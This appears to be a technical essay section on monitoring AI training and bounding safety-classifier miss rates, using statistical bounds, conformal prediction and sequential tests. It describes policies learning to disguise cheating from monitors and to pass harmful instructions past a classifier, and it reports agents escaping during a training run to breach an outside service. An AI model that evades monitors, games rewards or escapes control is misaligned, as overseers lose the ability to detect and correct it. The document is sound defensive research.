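When a team leaves a monitor out of training, the monitor's signal no longer improves the policy. Suppose 5% of a policy's outputs involve cheating and the monitor detects 90% of them, so 0.5% of outputs are undetected cheating. Training against the monitor might reduce cheating to 1% of outputs. If the policy also learned to disguise the remaining cheating, and detection fell to 10%, undetected cheating would rise to 0.9%. The monitor's alerts would drop from 4.5% of outputs to 0.1%, and the team would think it had almost solved the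 problem. If detection fell only to 60%, undetected cheating would be 0.4%, and training against the monitor would have helped. So whether to train against the monitor depends on whether doing so reduces bad behaviour by a larger factor than it increases the share the monitor misses, and a team can't learn this from the monitor.

If the monitor's score is not part of the reward, people have to act on what the monitor finds. They can stop a run, repair the test environment or clean the training data, all of which take longer than adding a penalty. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitors that cover all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and alert human responders. When OpenAI tested the new system on a replay of the July incident, an attack it already knew about, the system raised an alert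 about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. In a new incident in September, the system flagged a model's unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements, which include stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow its releases.

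Developers can also reintroduce the monitor's signal when they choose which training runs to keep. If 90% of runs produce a good policy, 9% produce one that cheats detectably, and 1% produce one that cheats undetected, developers who discard every flagged run and start again will end up with undetected cheating about 1.1% of the time, barely more than the original 1%. But if 90% of runs cheat detectably and the rest are split equally between good policies and undetected cheats, they will end up with undetected cheating half the time. Repairing the cause of an alert is therefore safer than rerunning training until the alerts stop.

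A team that wants some of the benefit of training on a monitor could put one classifier in the reward and hold back another to check the result. The check works only if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other, even though all were trained on similar data. A monitor of a different type may therefore be the better one to hold back. However, they measured this on attacks by people, and a policy trained for a long time might still find ways to fool both.

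Developers can't withhold a deployed filter's verdicts from outside users in the same way, because every blocked answer reveals one.

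## Bounding the classifier's error from one round to the next

In any round, developers can label a random sample of the current policy's outputs and use it to calculate an upper bound on the classifier's miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that get past it. They don't need to wait for the retraining loop to settle.

Suppose the car assistant's developers label 3,000 outputs and find no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of finding none is (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when m is about 0.1%. The developers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, meaning that the method gives a false bound at most 5% of the time.

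The method can fail in any round, so to keep the total chance of failure over ten rounds to 5%, the developers can allow each round 0.5%. A clean sample then gives a bound of about 0.18%. If they don't know how long the loop will run, they can allow round t a share of 5%/(t(t + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The bound is then 0.12% in round 1, 0.26% in round 10 and 0.41% in round 100.

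Bounds of this size are too loose for the most serious harms. An assistant that writes a million answers a day could give 1,800 harmful ones and stay within a bound of 0.18%. To certify a miss rate of one in a million, the developers would need about 3 million labelled outputs without a miss.

### Carrying the bound over to the next policy

Each bound covers one policy and one classifier, and no longer holds once the policy adapts to a new classifier. Suppose that on every prompt, the assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering with song lyrics that contain working instructions and pass the classifier. A sample of 3,000 answers has a 74% chance of containing no such lyrics. Retraining then raises the scores of all competing answers by 0.25 but leaves the lyrics' score unchanged. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.05, the odds of the lyrics rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, when the policy adapts.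 About 1.5% of answers are then harmful lyrics, eight times the bound of 0.18%.

Developers who train the policy themselves can finish training it, freeze both models, and then draw the sample. The bound stays valid until either model changes or users send different prompts. But developers get the bound too late to decide whether the new classifier is worth a policy training run, and they can't stop outside users from changing their prompts.

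To get a bound in advance, developers can run the new classifier on labelled outputs of the old policy and allow for the worst shift that could follow. They must keep these outputs out of the classifier's training data, or a clean result would mean little. The calculation below is our own and not a published certificate. If retraining changes no output's score by more than Δ, the earlier limit on how much more common any answer can become gives

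new miss rate ≤ exp(2λΔ/τ) · (new classifier's miss rate on the old policy's outputs)

The table applies this to a clean sample of 3,000 with the ten-round allowance, λ = 1 and Δ = 0.25.

| KL weight τ | Largest density ratio | Bound on the new miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.48% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | None |

At τ = 0.05, the developers would need about 40 million clean labels to get back to 0.29%. Limiting the size of each retraining step takes much less work. If no score moves by more than 0.0125, the ratio at τ = 0.05 is again 1.65.

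Bounding the miss rate is therefore easier than guaranteeing convergence. At λ/τ = 6.9, which the convergence theorems did not cover, a retraining step with Δ = 0.25 gives a bound of 5.6%, and one with Δ = 0.05 gives 0.35%.

Δ is as hard to determine for a deep network as the constant L was, because it is a maximum over every possible output, including those nobody has sampled. If the policy trains on pass-or-block verdicts, Δ is effectively 1, and at λ/τ = 6.9 the ratio is a million.

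Zhang and colleagues show how to allow for training that stops short of the optimum. If each answer's probability is within a factor of e^ν of its optimal value in both rounds, the density ratio grows by at most a further factor of e^(2ν). With ν = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.29% to 0.79%. However, ordinary policy training doesn't guarantee any particular ν.

The calculation also assumes a fixed reference policy. If each round measures the KL penalty from the last round's policy, the ratio depends on the whole reward, not just the change in scores. With rewards and harm scores between 0 and 1, λ = 1 and τ = 1, the ratio can reach e², about 7.4, even when retraining leaves the classifier unchanged.

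Tang and colleagues use an average in place of the largest ratio. They bound a reward model's error by the square root of its mean squared error on its training data, times a coverage coefficient √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence between the policy's outputs and those data. Applied to misses, this gives

new miss rate ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(miss rate on the old outputs)

The square root makes the bound much looser when misses are rare. An old bound of 0.18% becomes 4.2% even if the policy doesn't change. In this example, the average version is tighter only when the largest ratio is more than about 24 times the coefficient, which can happen if a few very rare answers become much more common.

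### Weighting each output by its own shift

A single worst-case ratio treats every output as if it had become much more common. Conformal prediction can instead give each labelled output its own weight. This method produces sets of possible labels that contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a tolerance the developers choose.

For each new output, the method calculates how badly each candidate label fits what the model has learned. It rejects a label that fits worse than nearly all the labelled examples do. If old and new outputs come from the same distribution, the fit of the new output's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the fits of the labelled examples, so the method rejects the true label with probability at most α.

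That argument fails when the new outputs depend on the old ones through a trained model. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. They correct for it by weighting each labelled example by the ratio of its likelihood under the new distribution to its likelihood under the old. Because the new distribution depends on the labelled data, the method recalculates this ratio for every example, as if that example had been the new one.

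Their theorem guarantees the stated coverage for any finite sample and any prediction model. It holds even without a finite sensitivity ε, so the new distribution may change sharply when the data change slightly. It requires that the rule linking texts to labels stays the same, that the new distribution produces nothing the old one couldn't, and that the density ratio is known. Developers can calculate this ratio for a policy they train, because they can compute the probability of each answer a language model writes, but they can't calculate it for outside users.

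Fannjiang and colleagues developed the method for protein design, but a safety filter could use it by passing an output only if "harmless" is the only label in the set. A harmful output then passes only when the set omits its true label, so the miss rate is at most α. The full method would require retraining the classifier and the policy for every labelled example. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate calibration sample out of training, which lets them treat the trained models as fixed.

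The guarantee causes false alarms when the policy changes a lot. With α = 0.1%, the filter needs about 100,000 calibration outputs before it can pass an output that has become 100 times more common, however harmless that output looks. Without a shift, about 1,000 would be enough. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also reweights its calibration data and warns that large ratios may require larger samples.

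The protein experiments show the same drawback. Fannjiang and colleagues drew new proteins with probability proportional to exp(strength × predicted quality), which is the KL-regularized optimum for a uniform reference policy and τ = 1/strength. On one set of fluorescent proteins, with a target of 90%, coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the sets were hardly larger than necessary. But with few training examples and strong optimization, many sets covered the entire range of possible values. In a second experiment, with proteins from a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the sets were infinite at a strength of 7. A filter with such a set would have to block the output or send it to a person.

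### Several rounds of feedback

The 2022 theorem covers one round. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any sequence of data with a joint probability density. The method treats the old and new examples as an unordered collection and weights each one by the probability that it came last. If the weights are exact, the coverage guarantee holds after any number of rounds.

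Computing the exact weights is rarely feasible, because it requires a sum over the possible orders of the data. The sum has about 52 million terms with 32 initial examples and 5 later ones added one at a time, and about 6 × 10³⁴ terms with 3,000 initial outputs and 10 later ones. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the terms for the last few steps, but the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

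In the paper's tests, the method's coverage stayed at or above the target over 5 and 10 steps of protein design and over 70 steps in which a model chose its own training examples, while simpler methods fell below it. Some of the method's intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how far the model could shift the data in each step kept the intervals finite without losing coverage, which is another reason to prefer small steps.

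Coverage here is an average over repeated runs of the whole procedure, so an average miss rate of 0.1% could mean a miss rate of 1% in one run out of ten and no misses in the rest. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a bound that holds in each round with high probability.

The method chooses among versions of the policy, for instance at different sampling temperatures, and does not change the judge. It estimates each version's risk from reweighted past data, assuming the worst possible loss for the next, unseen output, and adds a margin large enough to cover the biggest underestimate across all versions. Without this margin, choosing the version with the lowest estimate would tend to select one whose risk had been underestimated. If no version qualifies, the developers need a fallback policy already known to be safe enough,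 such as an assistant that declines all questions about locks.

The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows, and after six or ten rounds it may still be far from exact. Guo and colleagues report that their method kept to the target risk on a safe question-answering benchmark and when filtering medical claims.

All these methods assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish it from concept shift, in which that relation changes, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. A safety filter could face concept shift if users agreed that "polishing the silver" means disabling a car's immobilizer. Sentences that were harmless last month would then be instructions for theft, and reweighting last month's labels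 would not reveal the change.

### Lowering the threshold step by step

When developers don't know the density ratio, they can start from a filter that blocks everything and relax it gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a procedure for this that adjusts only the threshold of a fixed model. Let c be the filter's strictness, with c = 1 blocking every output. After collecting n labelled outputs at the current strictness, the developers calculate for each laxer value c

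observed loss at c + sampling margin + guard · (current strictness − c)

The developers move to the lowest c for which this sum is at most α, and stop when the steps become very small. They choose the guard, a number, to cover the policy's reaction. It must be at least the sensitivity of the losses, which here means the most their distribution can move per unit change in c.

The theorem assumes that the guard is large enough, that the loss changes continuously with c, and that stricter filters never have a higher loss on the same data. Under these conditions, it guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the true risk stays at or below α at every threshold deployed, and that the final threshold isn't much stricter than it needs to be. Li and colleagues call the first property "safety at anytime", where "anytime" means at every round of the procedure. They achieve it by dividing δ among the greatest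 number of rounds the procedure could take.

They tested the procedure on credit applications. Simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for automatic approval, and the sensitivity was at most 1.38. With 2,000 applicants per round, the overall risk, meaning the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and would run into serious payment trouble, stayed below the limit of α = 0.3 whenever the guard exceeded the sensitivity, and also for some smaller guards. However, this limit was lenient. Half of the applicants in the data were in the class with serious payment trouble, so a limit of 0.3 allows automatic approval for up to 60% of that class.

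A safety filter would need a much lower limit, such as α = 0.1%. No step can exceed α divided by the guard, so with a guard of 1.38, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 would take at least about 690 deployments. If harmful outputs are rare, the sensitivity may be lower and the steps larger, but developers would have to know that before they start. They would also have to repeat the procedure after each retraining, because a new classifier changes how the policy responds to a given threshold.

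### Bounds that allow stopping at any time

The bound for 3,000 outputs assumes that the developers fixed the sample size in advance. If they check after every label and stop when the result looks good, they will report a false bound more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests let them stop at any point and still keep that rate at or below 5%. The version below follows from Ville's inequality, a standard theorem about fair bets.

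Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and halves the stake after each miss. If the current miss rate is p, this multiplies the stake by 1 − p/2 on average, so dividing by 1 − p/2 each time makes the bet fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars in a fair game. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1/(1 − p/2) is at least e^(p/2), gives a bound that holds at all times at once with 95% probability. After n labelled outputs with k misses,

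average miss rate so far ≤ (6.0 + 1.4k)/n

A sample of 3,000 with no misses now gives a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, because the bound must hold no matter when testing stops. After ten rounds of this size, the bound is 0.02% if there were no misses and about 0.07% if there were ten in total.

The bet stays fair even if the classifier and policy change after every output, in any way and with any dependence on the past, as long as each labelled output is drawn at random from the current policy's outputs. This requires no limit on ε or the density ratio, for the same reason that the no-regret theorem required none.

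The bound applies to the average miss rate over the rounds so far, not to later rounds. An average of 0.02% over ten rounds could mean nine rounds with no misses and a tenth with a miss rate of 0.2%. To estimate the miss rate on the latest policy, a team still needs a fresh sample from it.

### When the labeller makes the same mistakes

The bounds in this section cover only the misses that the labeller recognizes. If the labeller recognizes a fraction *a* of the harmful outputs that pass the classifier, the true miss rate is the labelled rate divided by *a*. A bound of 0.18% becomes 0.35% if *a* is one half and 1.8% if *a* is one tenth. If the labeller misses every harmful output that the classifier misses, *a* is zero, and the bound shows only that the two agree.

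A labeller's general accuracy is a poor estimate of *a*, the labeller's accuracy on the harmful outputs that the classifier misses. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful outputs are blunt and 10 are locksmith stories. A labeller who recognizes all the blunt ones and half of the stories labels 95% of the outputs correctly. The classifier blocks the blunt ones, so only the stories can be misses, and *a* is 50%.

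The two judges of the MAGIC defender disagreed about how often its answers were harmful. The training judge labelled about 6 answers to 320 requests as harmful, which would give a 95% upper bound of about 3.7%, while GPT-4o labelled 13% as harmful. A larger sample labelled by the training judge would only have tightened that bound, without resolving the disagreement.

Retraining can also reduce a over time, because the harmful outputs that remain after several rounds tend to be ones that both the classifier and the labeller accept. The labelled miss rate could then fall every round while the true miss rate rises. Tang and colleagues note that developers typically can't use preference labels to observe a reward model's error relative to the true reward.

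Rechecking only the alleged misses can make this worse. Suppose the labeller wrongly calls 0.5% of outputs harmful misses. A sample of 3,000 would then contain about 15 false misses, and the bound, with the ten-round allowance, would be about 0.9% even if the classifier missed nothing. Reviewing those 15 would remove them and bring the bound back down to 0.18%, but it would not find any harmful outputs that the labeller had accepted.

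Rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs also gives a poor estimate of *a*, because at a true miss rate of 0.18% a sample of 3,000 contains only about five harmful outputs. Developers can instead have experts write disguised answers that they know to be harmful, and mix them into the labelling queue. If the labeller catches all of 60 such answers, *a* is at least 95% with 95% confidence. This holds only for disguises like the ones the experts wrote, and the policy may have found others. The experts should therefore base their answers on the policy's latest outputs and check whether the instructions in those outputs would work, which takes far longer than reading them.
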